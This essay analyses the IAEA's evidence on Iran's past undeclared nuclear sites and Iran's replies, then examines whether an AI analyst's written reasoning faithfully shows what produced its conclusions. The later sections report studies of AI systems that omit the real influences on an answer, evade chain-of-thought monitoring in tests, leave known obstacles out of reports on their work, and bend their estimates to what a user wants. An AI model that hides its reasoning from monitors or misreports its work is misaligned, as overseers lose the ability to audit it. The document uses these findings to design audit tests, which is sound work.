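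The agency concluded that Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant for uranium conversion. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) gives the fullest public account of the agency's reasoning. The three have followed Iran's programme for years, but they are not neutral, because they favoured referring Iran to the Security Council. By their account, the agency assessed that Iran cleaned out the plant in late 2003 and early 2004, sorted the equipment into 13 containers by level of contamination, and considered 5 of them "essential". The equipment included small cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. Swipe samples could not reveal how Iran sorted the containers, so that finding must depend on documents or informants. Iran calls the documents fabricated and objects that the agency never asked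 it about the cylinders.

The agency believes that the containers eventually went to an open-air warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, revealed the warehouse at the United Nations on 27 September 2018. In *Revealed*, Albright, Heinonen and colleagues used commercial satellite images to show that Iran had been emptying it that year. Inspectors took samples in 2019 and still found uranium.

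Iran describes Turquzabad as ordinary industrial storage for goods such as detergents, food, textiles, tyres and scrap metal. It says the ground changed because a tenant had to restore the land for the landlord. It also says that workers cut up the containers on site and that none left intact. The agency had estimated how long such work would take and concluded that containers had left intact. Iran then showed officials film of a container being taken apart much faster than the agency had estimated. The film shows that quick dismantling is possible, but not that it happened at Turquzabad.

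Particles from Turquzabad had the same signature as particles from the Jabr Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Laboratories (JHL), a declared research site in Tehran. This laboratory result is probably the strongest evidence in the agency's account. The agency concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or equipment from Varamin and JHL at the Turquzabad warehouse from 2009 to 2018, and that nobody outside Iran knows where it is now.

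### Lavisan-Shian and Marivan: the metal and the explosive tests

The agency has no particles from Lavisan-Shian. Iran razed the site, a former headquarters of its weapons programme, in late 2003 and early 2004. Albright and colleagues write that inspectors visited in June 2004 but could not take useful samples because the site had been cleared so thoroughly, though PBS reported that inspectors never visited. Iran refused to let inspectors examine the rubble. It says the city needed the land for an expressway, and it gave the agency legal documents to that effect. The documents could be genuine even if the government also wanted to destroy evidence.

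The agency's case depends on a gap in the uranium accounts at JHL. Scientists there made about 10 kg of uranium metal in undeclared experiments. Iran later declared that the metal had gone to its conversion plant at Isfahan, but the agency believes that some of it never arrived. The agency assesses that on at least two occasions in 2003, people at Lavisan-Shian drilled and processed natural uranium from this stock to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. It cannot determine whether the missing metal was used up, was mixed with declared material or still exists.

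Iran answers that the material at JHL has been under agency seal since 2003 and that there was never an imbalance. A seal shows that nobody opened a container after inspectors closed it, but it cannot show what happened before. Iran also says the claim about a uranium metal disc is new, although the agency had included it in its February report.

Marivan had a support area and an outdoor site for explosives. The agency assesses that Iran carried out explosive tests there in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, which compress the core of a bomb. The site is linked to Lavisan-Shian partly because the same type of neutron detector housing appeared at both. The agency also believes that Iran planned a test with a complete device and a harmless uranium core, but has no information on whether Iran carried it out.

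Iran says the buildings had belonged to a mine and that specialists used the area to destroy old munitions. It attributes the demolition of one building to scrap-metal thieves. Inspectors could not enter the control bunker when they visited in August 2020, and Iran later demolished it, removing the evidence that might have shown whether the site was a munitions depot or a test site.

Albright and colleagues report that the agency calls Marivan and Lavisan-Shian "no longer outstanding" and expressly distinguishes this from "resolved". The agency had stopped asking for answers about the two sites but had not accepted Iran's account of what happened there. The Congressional Research Service, however, lists the nuclear material at one of the three sampled sites, evidently Marivan, as a question that Iran and the agency "resolved" in 2023.

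### Which links an outsider can check

| Link | Basis | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Iran emptied the Turquzabad warehouse in 2018 | Commercial satellite images | The images, which anyone can buy |
| Turquzabad and Varamin had uranium particles | Agency samples | Not the laboratory data, but Iran accepts that the particles were there |
| Particles at Turquzabad match those at JHL | Agency samples | Nothing |
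| Containers went from Varamin to Turquzabad | Satellite imagery and other information | Very little; Iran says the agency relied on one poor image |
| Varamin was a conversion plant | Agency samples and unpublished information | Only that uranium was there |
| Iran tested implosion systems at Marivan | Partly photographs that Iran attributes to Israel | The look of a published photograph, but not its authenticity |
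| Uranium metal is missing from JHL | Confidential accounts and records | Nothing |

The links that outsiders can check mostly concern buildings and containers, while those about what happened inside rest on unpublished evidence. That evidence can still be strong, since the agency's inspectors took the samples themselves and Iran could challenge the results in private. But a diplomat on the Board has to accept the match between Turquzabad and JHL on the agency's word, and much of the case for a connection between the sites depends on that match.

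Some disputes would be easy to settle with access to the files. For example, the letters would show whether the agency gave Iran detailed information in 2019 about the basis for its questions, as the agency says, or gave it none, as Iran maintains.

Iran complains that the report covers four sites although the Board's request mentioned only two, while Albright and colleagues complain that it covers too few. They count roughly 15 other major sites in the Iranian archive, which the agency has in full. They also believe that the programme continued after 2003 in a smaller and better hidden form, and that the word "structured" makes it seem to have stopped then. An evidence bundle could have answered both complaints about coverage by listing the sites the agency considered and its reasons for leaving some out.

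### Iran's reply: sabotage and hostile sources

*Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/1297, gives sabotage as the most probable source of the uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin. Iran wrote that its security services had recently found further clues and that more documents could follow. It did not name the saboteurs, say when they acted or explain how they got in. It added that nobody could expect recordings from Turquzabad, because cameras were installed only after the site had appeared in the media.

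The matrix should have a column for sabotage, because the possibility of sabotage weakens what looks like the agency's best confirmation. Israel named a warehouse, and inspectors then found uranium there in their own swipe samples. This would normally be strong support for the tip, but if Israeli agents had planted the particles, Israel would have known where inspectors would find them, and the samples would not be independent of the source they seemed to confirm.

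Other evidence is harder to explain by sabotage. The agency observed containers moving to and from the site from 2010 to 2018, starting long before Netanyahu's speech. If the match with JHL is right, the saboteurs would also have needed material from an Iranian laboratory, or something with the same signature. Iran says it has never seen the data behind the match. Releasing the data to a few experts acceptable to both sides would therefore test the sabotage explanation better than taking more swipe samples at a site that has long been empty.

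Iran's second objection is that the agency should use only "verified, credible, and non-controversial sources", and that the main findings come entirely from Israel, a hostile state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran is right to ask how much depends on one source, as the case of Curveball showed. But its proposed rule goes too far, because an accused state can make any source controversial by disputing it. The agency's own samples and its accounting at JHL also contradict the claim that the main findings come entirely from Israel.

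Its third objection is that the Board closed these questions in 2015. The agency found the particles in 2019 and 2020, so the earlier assessment could not have covered them. The objection is stronger for Lavisan-Shian, which the agency examined in 2004 and where it has taken no new samples.

Iran correctly notes in its favour that the agency found no credible indications of an undeclared structured programme still running in Iran in 2025. This is compatible with a finding about the early 2000s, but summaries of the report that omit the 2025 finding give the impression that a programme is in progress.

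Neither account is complete. Iran does not explain why it kept demolishing or altering places that inspectors wanted to see, or how sabotage would account for the gap at JHL. The agency cannot say where the missing material is, and it does not identify the "other possible related locations" that it includes in the programme. Iran says some uranium at Turquzabad was enriched up to 18%. The agency has no assessment of where that uranium came from, and the Varamin plant cannot have produced it because conversion does not enrich uranium.

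The IAEA also found evidence, which Albright and colleagues describe as conclusive, that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions for upcoming inspections. Consistent answers from Iran would therefore be even weaker evidence than usual.

### What the Board found in June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time since 2005. It cited Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly on undeclared material and activities. The Board noted the conclusions about Iran's past activities in its resolution (IAEA, 2025), but it did not find that Iran had built a weapon or was building one.

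This makes the finding harder to refute than the full account of the programme. It depends on only three premises: the agency asked questions it was entitled to ask, Iran had a duty to answer them, and its answers were late or not credible. If someone proved that every photograph from Israel was a forgery, the uranium would still be there and Iran would still owe an explanation. Proof of sabotage would weaken the finding more, because Iran could not explain something it did not know about, though the Board could still cite the demolished bunker.

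The Arms Control Association, a US group that supports arms control agreements, reaches a similar conclusion in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. It considers the breach clearly established but finds nothing in the IAEA's report that indicates whether Iran intends to build weapons in future.

In the same resolution, the Board found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. That finding concerned unexplained material from the past. Inspectors were still working at Iran's declared plants at the time. They had made 493 inspections there in 2024, according to figures Iran quotes from the agency's annual report, and had concluded that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful activities that year.

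### From signs of a breach to no verification

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from the next day until 24 June, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and by 19 November the agency had inspected many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The following day, the Board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

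The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's report of 4 June, states that Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, 13 of which were unaffected by the attacks of June 2025. During the reporting period, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which accounts for three of the 13, so damage alone cannot explain the loss of access.

The agency could only estimate Iran's stock of enriched uranium as of 13 June 2025. Its estimate included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. It had verified 432.9 kg of that and estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' operating records. The agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium stock for any later date.

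The old and new problems differ greatly in scale. The agency's threshold for a possible nuclear explosive is 10 tonnes of natural uranium, a thousand times the 10 kg of metal made at JHL. That metal matters for what it suggests about weapons work. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235, and the unverified stock contains up to 265 kg. Yet the agency has not found that Iran diverted any of this stock.

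"We found signs of a breach" and "we can no longer verify" therefore need different answers. Finding all 440.9 kg in storage tomorrow would largely settle the worry about the stock but would not explain the particles at Varamin, just as a convincing explanation for the particles would not locate the stock. The Congressional Research Service quotes the agency as saying it has permanently lost its continuous record of some other items, such as centrifuges, so access would not fill every gap in its records.

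In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The vehicles could be there to move uranium, clear debris or strengthen the entrance. A month later, Iran's foreign minister said that the enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The images do not show enough to confirm or refute his statement.

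Iran's refusal of access is also ambiguous. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the threat of further attacks. A state that had moved its uranium to a secret plant would refuse inspections, but so might one that feared an inspector's report would help an enemy choose targets. The agency holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but that legal position is not evidence of where the uranium is.

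Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how little a declaration is worth without a visit. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled because of the attacks. A year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. In June 2026, the Board adopted another resolution on Iran, again reminding it of its duty to give early notice of new facilities. By November 2026, the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

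Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). At the Board's meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the November report, correctly said that the report does not prove that Iran diverted material to weapons, but the agency could not rule out diversion either.

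## Whether an AI analyst's written reasoning is what produced its conclusion

The IAEA's report on Iran gives reasons for its findings, and readers normally assume that the inspectors reached the findings for those reasons. A language model, however, can write a good argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way. If an AI analyst's draft on the workshop cites the supplier's document (E3) as grounds for concluding that there was contamination, an auditor needs to know whether E3 influenced that conclusion.

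Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the conclusion. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways a model's text can fail this test, by including reasons that played no part in the conclusion or by omitting something that did. Omissions are harder to notice because the remaining text may still make sense. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that faithful reasoning can also be wrong, since a model can make a mistake and record it accurately. An auditor can use such a record to find the mistake.

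### Three records of the same judgment

An AI analyst can leave three kinds of record. Its chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. A justification is an explanation it writes afterwards, such as when someone asks why it chose contamination. In a logged pipeline, a program splits the work into separate calls to the model and stores the exact input and output of each. For the workshop, one call might extract the claims in E3, another might rate how likely E3 is under each explanation, and ordinary software could then apply Bayes' rule.

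| Record | What an auditor can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Which sources and explanations the model mentioned, and whether its written steps follow | Influences that the text omits |
| Justification after the answer | Whether the argument is sound and the sources support it | How the model reached the answer |
| Logged pipeline | What each call received and returned, and what changes when someone alters one input | Why a call returned what it did |

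The justification is the weakest evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model writes it after reaching the answer. Chains of thought may be somewhat better evidence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study which found that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text a model shows its users.

To use that advantage, the agency would need the original chain of thought, because an auditor who received only a summary would be checking somebody's account of the reasoning. Developers have reasons to withhold the original, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw text. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought with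 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for a pilot risk assessment.

A pipeline's main advantage is that it limits what can influence each step. If the call that rates E3 receives only the document and the three explanations, the name of the accused state cannot affect the rating unless the document reveals it or the model recognises the case from its training. A single long chain of thought lacks this protection because the whole file is in the model's context throughout.

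Splitting a judgment into inspectable steps may make it somewhat less accurate. Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, asked four models which of four skills each of 11 fraction problems required. In one version, the models solved each problem and labelled every step with the skill it used. In the other, they filled in a table of problems and skills directly. Tables assembled from the labelled steps had an average overlap of 0.809 with the experts' table, against 0.877 for the direct answers, and varied more from run to run. But with the steps, the researchers could trace disagreements to particular causes, such as the rule for labelling a step. The models wrote all their steps in one response, so a pipeline with separate calls might do better or worse.

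A log is also much more useful if someone can run the steps again. The agency would have to record the model version, its settings and the full text of each instruction, and keep access to that version. If a developer withdraws the model, auditors can still read the log but can no longer test what would have happened with different evidence.

Some practitioners log people's judgments instead. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by people who are building an AI-based intelligence service, argues that a model's account of its reasoning "cannot be relied upon as a faithful record". In their system, the software sorts and flags material, and human analysts decide how much weight to give it. The system stores each decision with its source and never revises it, so that they can later score the decision against events. They acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated the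 approach over a long period. The rule against revision would work equally well for an AI analyst's judgments.

### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues provided early evidence of unfaithful reasoning in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), they added biasing features to questions, such as a suggestion that a wrong answer was right, or reordered the options in a multiple-choice question. These changes could alter a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

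Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), both studies found that models often based an answer on a hint without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. The test by Zhou and colleagues showed that newer models still do this.

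This design gives strong evidence of omission because researchers ask the same question with and without the hint, so if the answer changes consistently, the hint must have caused the change. It gives weaker evidence of how often models omit reasons in ordinary work, where nobody plants hints and the questions are harder. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task.

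Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

| What goes wrong | Test | Version for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then constructs reasons for it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it | Add a remark that a senior official expects contamination |
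| The model needs to write the text, but the text does not describe its actual computation | Alter the reasoning partway through, and check whether the answer changes as it should | Change the date of the supplier's test to one after the inspection |
| The exact wording carries information that readers cannot see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and check whether performance drops | Paraphrase the comparison of E3 with the satellite images (E4) |

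Researchers found that, by mid-October 2026, no leading developer had reported results for a full set of tests of whether an AI's written reasoning produced its conclusion. A treaty body would have to run the tests itself, preferably on cases like its own.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) expresses similar requirements as three properties. A chain of thought is *sufficient* if reading it makes the model's answer easier to predict. It is *complete* if, once someone has read it, the original file adds little to that prediction. It is *necessary* if altering it changes the answer. An AI analyst's reasoning could be sufficient but not complete. It might end with "contamination is therefore most likely", which makes the answer easy to predict, even though the official's remark decided which explanation the analyst chose.

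The length of an AI analyst's written reasoning does not show how much the reasoning influenced its conclusion. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. An auditor who sees two pages on rival explanations therefore cannot assume that the model was still undecided when it wrote them.

### Why hard problems leave a written trace

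*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, explains why the text can still be informative. Part of the argument is based on the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models. A Transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing information through a fixed number of layers for each token. A long enough series of dependent steps does not fit into those layers, so the model has to use the text as working memory, writing down intermediate results and reading them back. People can usually follow this text because models learn to write from human language.

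Korbak and colleagues call this the *necessity* to think out loud. Models also have a *propensity* to do so: they often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Propensity is less dependable, because a change in training can remove it. Even on hard tasks, necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the most important part may be missing.

It is unclear how much of a compliance judgment requires a model to write out its reasoning. Multiplying twelve probabilities takes several steps, so a model working without other tools would probably have to write some of them down. But a model may form the impression that a supplier's document "looks genuine" without writing any steps, and in the workshop case that impression can decide the outcome.

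How complete the written reasoning must be depends on why it is being read. Korbak and colleagues were mainly concerned with monitoring, in which another system reads a chain of thought to catch misbehaviour such as sabotage. One revealing sentence can be enough for that. An auditor of a compliance judgment needs to know every influence that changed the conclusion, so good results in monitoring do not establish that the same text is adequate for an audit.

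*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what an auditor needs. It measures *legibility*, whether a person can follow the written reasoning, and *coverage*, whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several leading models scored well on both on difficult benchmarks. High coverage means that the written argument is enough to reach the conclusion, but the model may still have reached it another way.

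### OpenAI's measurements up to GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that chains of thought might become less informative as developers changed how they trained and built models. OpenAI's measurements in 2026 suggest that this is happening. One measure, "controllability", is the share of cases in which a model follows an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model cannot easily shape its reasoning for whoever reads it.

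In March 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In the accompanying study of more than 13 models, most scored below 10%, although they could control their final answers in 38% to 69% of cases. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than its predecessors, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported:

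| Model | Controllability, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking's score does not belong in this table because it applies to reasoning of 10,000 characters, and longer reasoning tends to lower the score. The three models in the table are comparable, and the increase is far too large to be noise in a test with more than 13,000 tasks.

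OpenAI's system card for Astra, its safety report on the model, described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more specific finding from the card that, with full context, monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Davies and Bearman add that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought is "greatly expanded". This is probably the most important change for an audit. It weakens the argument from necessity, because the model can complete more tasks without writing any reasoning for an auditor to read.

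According to OpenAI's safety overview, these findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it routinely conceals its reasons. OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Davies and Bearman also note that a model able to control its reasoning may not use that ability. But if an honest model omits its reasons, a treaty body's auditor is left with the same gap in the evidence.

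Other developers have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but still legible. It also reported that Argon was no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for length. Anthropic reported slightly higher controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1 than for an earlier version. Anthropic's internal audits have consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models.

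OpenAI expects the decline to continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that stronger base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, can increase controllability. In the study published in March, by contrast, one form of reinforcement learning reduced controllability to less than a tenth. The effect presumably depends on the kind of training, so an outsider cannot predict it just from knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning.

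*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI also found it more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In the workshop case, its draft could leave out a failed attempt to contact the supplier.

A treaty body should therefore repeat its tests with every new model instead of relying on results for the previous one. It might also keep an older model for some steps. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might prefer an earlier version if a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training, and an agency that values inspectable reasoning over speed could make the same choice.

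### Fourteen models under pressure

A chain of thought that omits an influence does the most harm when that influence should have had no effect, such as an official's wish for a particular finding. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether such a wish changes a model's analysis of data. They invented five years of price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which joined a merger. They knew the right answer because they had built the merger's effect into the data. By the end of the period, the merger had raised prices by about 4.2% on average across six departments, with all of the increase in three of them. Standard methods that average over the whole period after the merger give about 2%.

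Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data under three instructions, with nothing else changed. The neutral instruction asked them to determine the effect of mergers on prices. The other two began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger" or the same sentence with "did not raise". Most models ran each version 30 times, and the Gemini models ran each 15 times. The total was 2,160 runs, including those on a second dataset that relabelled the hospitals as shops.

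The models that were most accurate under the neutral instruction were often the ones whose estimates changed most when the instruction favored a particular result. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to show no increase. Instructions to find an increase usually raised the estimates. The pattern was similar for the shops. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable.

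Allen and Peterson calculated the movement for each department:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

A model that estimates 2% when neutral and 0.5% under pressure has a compliance of 0.75, and a model whose estimate does not change has a compliance of 0. This measure may exaggerate how much the accurate models complied. The true effect was zero in three of the six departments, so an accurate model's neutral estimate there would be close to zero. If that estimate fell from 0.1% to exactly zero under pressure, the model would score 1, the same as a model that had abandoned a large finding. This exaggeration cannot explain the whole pattern, however, because the accurate models' overall estimates also fell strongly.

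Another objection is that "I want to show" is a request for advocacy, which a helpful assistant might reasonably provide. Allen and Peterson answer that a model could present the results favourably without changing the estimate. This is a fair standard for an analyst, though perhaps not for a lawyer. A treaty body can avoid part of the problem by giving neutral instructions, but material in the file may create similar pressure, such as a memo saying that "the Board expects progress on this case". The experiment did not test this.

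The merger's effect built up gradually, so the best analysis allowed for a delay, which also made the estimate larger. Few runs did this, and those that did came disproportionately from leading models that had been told to show an increase. A reviewer checking such a run would see a good methodological choice and could not tell that the same model might have left it out if the user had wanted the opposite result.

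Allen and Peterson recommend analysing the same question under neutral, confirming and disconfirming instructions. For the workshop, the agency could separately ask the AI analyst to assess the evidence, to show that the state carried out conversion, and to show that it did not. If the estimated probabilities of conversion were 25%, 29% and 22%, the wording would matter little. If they were 25%, 60% and 5%, the bundle should include all three figures, since the 25% would depend heavily on the wording.

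### The removal test

Changing the instructions shows whether a model responds to something it should ignore. The removal test compares results with and without an item of evidence to show whether the model responds to evidence it claims to have used. In the workshop case, given the figures in the matrix, dropping E3 should raise the probability of secret conversion (H1) from 25% to 49%.

Suppose the AI analyst gives the following results:

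| Item removed | H1 according to the matrix | H1 according to the AI analyst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 26% |
| Supplier's document (E3) | 49% | 28% |
| Satellite images (E4) | 10% | 11% |

With all the evidence included, the AI analyst's answer agrees almost exactly with the matrix, and an auditor who checked only that answer would be satisfied. But removing E3 hardly changes the answer, so something else must be keeping the probability of conversion low. If the analyst combines evidence roughly as Bayes' rule does, these results imply starting odds of about 1 to 7 for conversion against contamination, instead of the 1 to 3 stated in the bundle. The bundle would then overstate how much the conclusion depends on E3 and understate how much it depends on the starting odds. If E3 later proved to be a forgery, the AI analyst would change its view much less than the agency would expect.

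The test needs repeated runs because a model's answers vary. If estimates of H1 have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs, the difference between one run with E3 and one without it has a standard deviation of about 14 points. A single pair of runs could easily fail to show a true shift of 24 points. With 20 runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to about 3 points, and the shift would be clear.

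The deletion also has to be complete. If an earlier call summarised E3 and the summary remains in the file, the model still has the information. A provenance record lets a program find and remove everything derived from E3. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) points out that deletion also shortens the input and moves later text, which can change the output by itself. A simple control is to delete an irrelevant document of the same length and see how much the answer changes.

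A model may have used a piece of evidence even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. *SELD* (2026) tested the effect of deleting a key sentence from a text and, separately, a control sentence of equal length. In 63% to 78% of these pairs, the answer stayed the same both times. Among pairs with unchanged answers, a measure of how far the model's probabilities had shifted distinguished the key sentence from the control in 70% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The study's own detection method reached 83%. The agency should therefore compare probabilities before and after a removal, because the conclusion "contamination is more likely" can stay the same while its probability falls from 90% to 55%.

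An answer may also stay the same because the remaining evidence is enough to support it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested deletion on puzzles that involve working out an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In one puzzle, only one example contained the Pali word for "is", and two questions could not be answered without it. In another, the examples left after the deletion still contained everything needed. The two laboratory results in the workshop case overlap in a similar way. Before the test, the agency should write down which removals ought to matter and by how much, so that nobody can invent an explanation for the result afterwards.

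Asking the model which evidence it relied on is not an adequate substitute. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) examined cases in which removing a word changed what a model wrote, even though the model judged that removing it would make no difference.

Auditors can alter evidence as well as remove it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent with their own statements, describes a test that changes the factor a model cited as decisive in its chain of thought. If the AI analyst writes that the date of the supplier's test was decisive, an auditor can move the date by two years and rerun the analysis. If the conclusion stays the same, the date was probably not the real reason for it.

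### Whether checkable steps are enough

A critic might object that it doesn't matter whether the written reasoning produced the conclusion if people can check the reasoning itself. A proof that a mathematician found in a dream is still valid if every line follows. On this view, the agency should judge the AI analyst's text by its content, like any other submitted argument. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat a model's written steps as claims to examine against outside criteria instead of as evidence of how the model thinks.

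The argument is convincing for single steps. For example, a reviewer can judge the step from "two laboratories found uranium on separate samples" to "the particles were in the workshop" by reading both laboratory reports and looking for a shared source of contamination. It makes no difference whether the model derived the step from the reports or guessed it. The same is true of a translation or a sum. For work of this kind, a treaty body could probably use a model with a completely hidden chain of thought.

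Weighing evidence is different because no step is clearly right or wrong. The workshop matrix contains four figures that distinguish conversion from contamination, two for E3 and two for E4. The table shows what happens if an AI analyst leans slightly towards one answer and changes each figure by no more than 0.1:

| Figure | Leaning towards contamination | Original | Leaning towards conversion |
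|---|---|---|---|
| E3 if there was conversion | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E3 if the equipment was contaminated | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| E4 if there was conversion | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| E4 if the equipment was contaminated | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| **Probability of conversion (H1)** | **11%** | **25%** | **48%** |

A reviewer could hardly reject any of these figures individually. But if the threshold for requesting access were 20%, the case would be closed under the first column and inspectors would return under the last. Reading the model's steps does not show whether it arrived at the figures from the evidence or from a preference for one answer, but running it repeatedly with different instructions might.

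The model's selection of evidence is even harder to check. The model decides which of several thousand documents to cite, which explanations to list and when to stop looking. Every step in the finished text may be correct even if the model dropped an explanation because it fit poorly with the expected answer. Emmons and colleagues' coverage measure doesn't solve this, because a one-sided argument can contain all the reasoning a person needs to reach its conclusion. The delayed effect in the hospital data was a similar problem, because the method was correct and the fault was in when the models chose it.

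A pipeline can reduce the scope for selective reasoning. One call could list explanations before any call receives the detailed evidence. Another could rate each document separately, without access to earlier calls' conclusions, and fixed software could combine the ratings. Analytica already works partly this way, although a language model chooses its weights. But some evidence makes sense only in combination. The date on E3, for example, means little until someone compares it with the customs record. The agency would therefore need a few calls that receive several items together, and auditors should concentrate their removal tests on those calls.

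### How human analysts compare

People also partly reconstruct the reasons they give. An inspector who begins to suspect a state after a hostile meeting may later sincerely attribute the suspicion to a gap in the state's records. Practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief say that analysts have historically formed much of their judgment by reflex and recorded it poorly. The ACH experiment with the four tribes showed a similar mismatch between analysts' assessments and their answers.

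Zhang and colleagues explain that psychologists study people's thinking by asking them to speak while they work on a problem, and have specified the conditions under which such reports are valid and complete. In educational testing, researchers check what a person says against outside criteria instead of assuming that it accurately shows the person's thinking. Like these spoken reports, a chain of thought appears during the work, whereas most intelligence reports give reasons that someone wrote up later. In this respect, a treaty body may get a better record from a machine than from its own staff.

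Human conclusions vary as well. Allen and Peterson describe an earlier study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight negative effect, to 2.93, almost a tripling of the odds. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the differences. Agencies tolerate some inconsistency in people, often without measuring it, so it would be unreasonable to reject an AI analyst for the same degree of inconsistency.

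An agency should still test an AI analyst despite this comparison, because it can run tests on a machine that are impossible with people. An inspector who has read E3 cannot forget it and judge the workshop afresh, or repeat that fresh judgment 20 times under each of three instructions. An AI analyst can do both in an afternoon. Testing also matters because the AI's errors may spread further. If 190 evaluation groups each have their own habits, some of their mistakes will differ, but a single model used for every state could make the same mistake in every evaluation.

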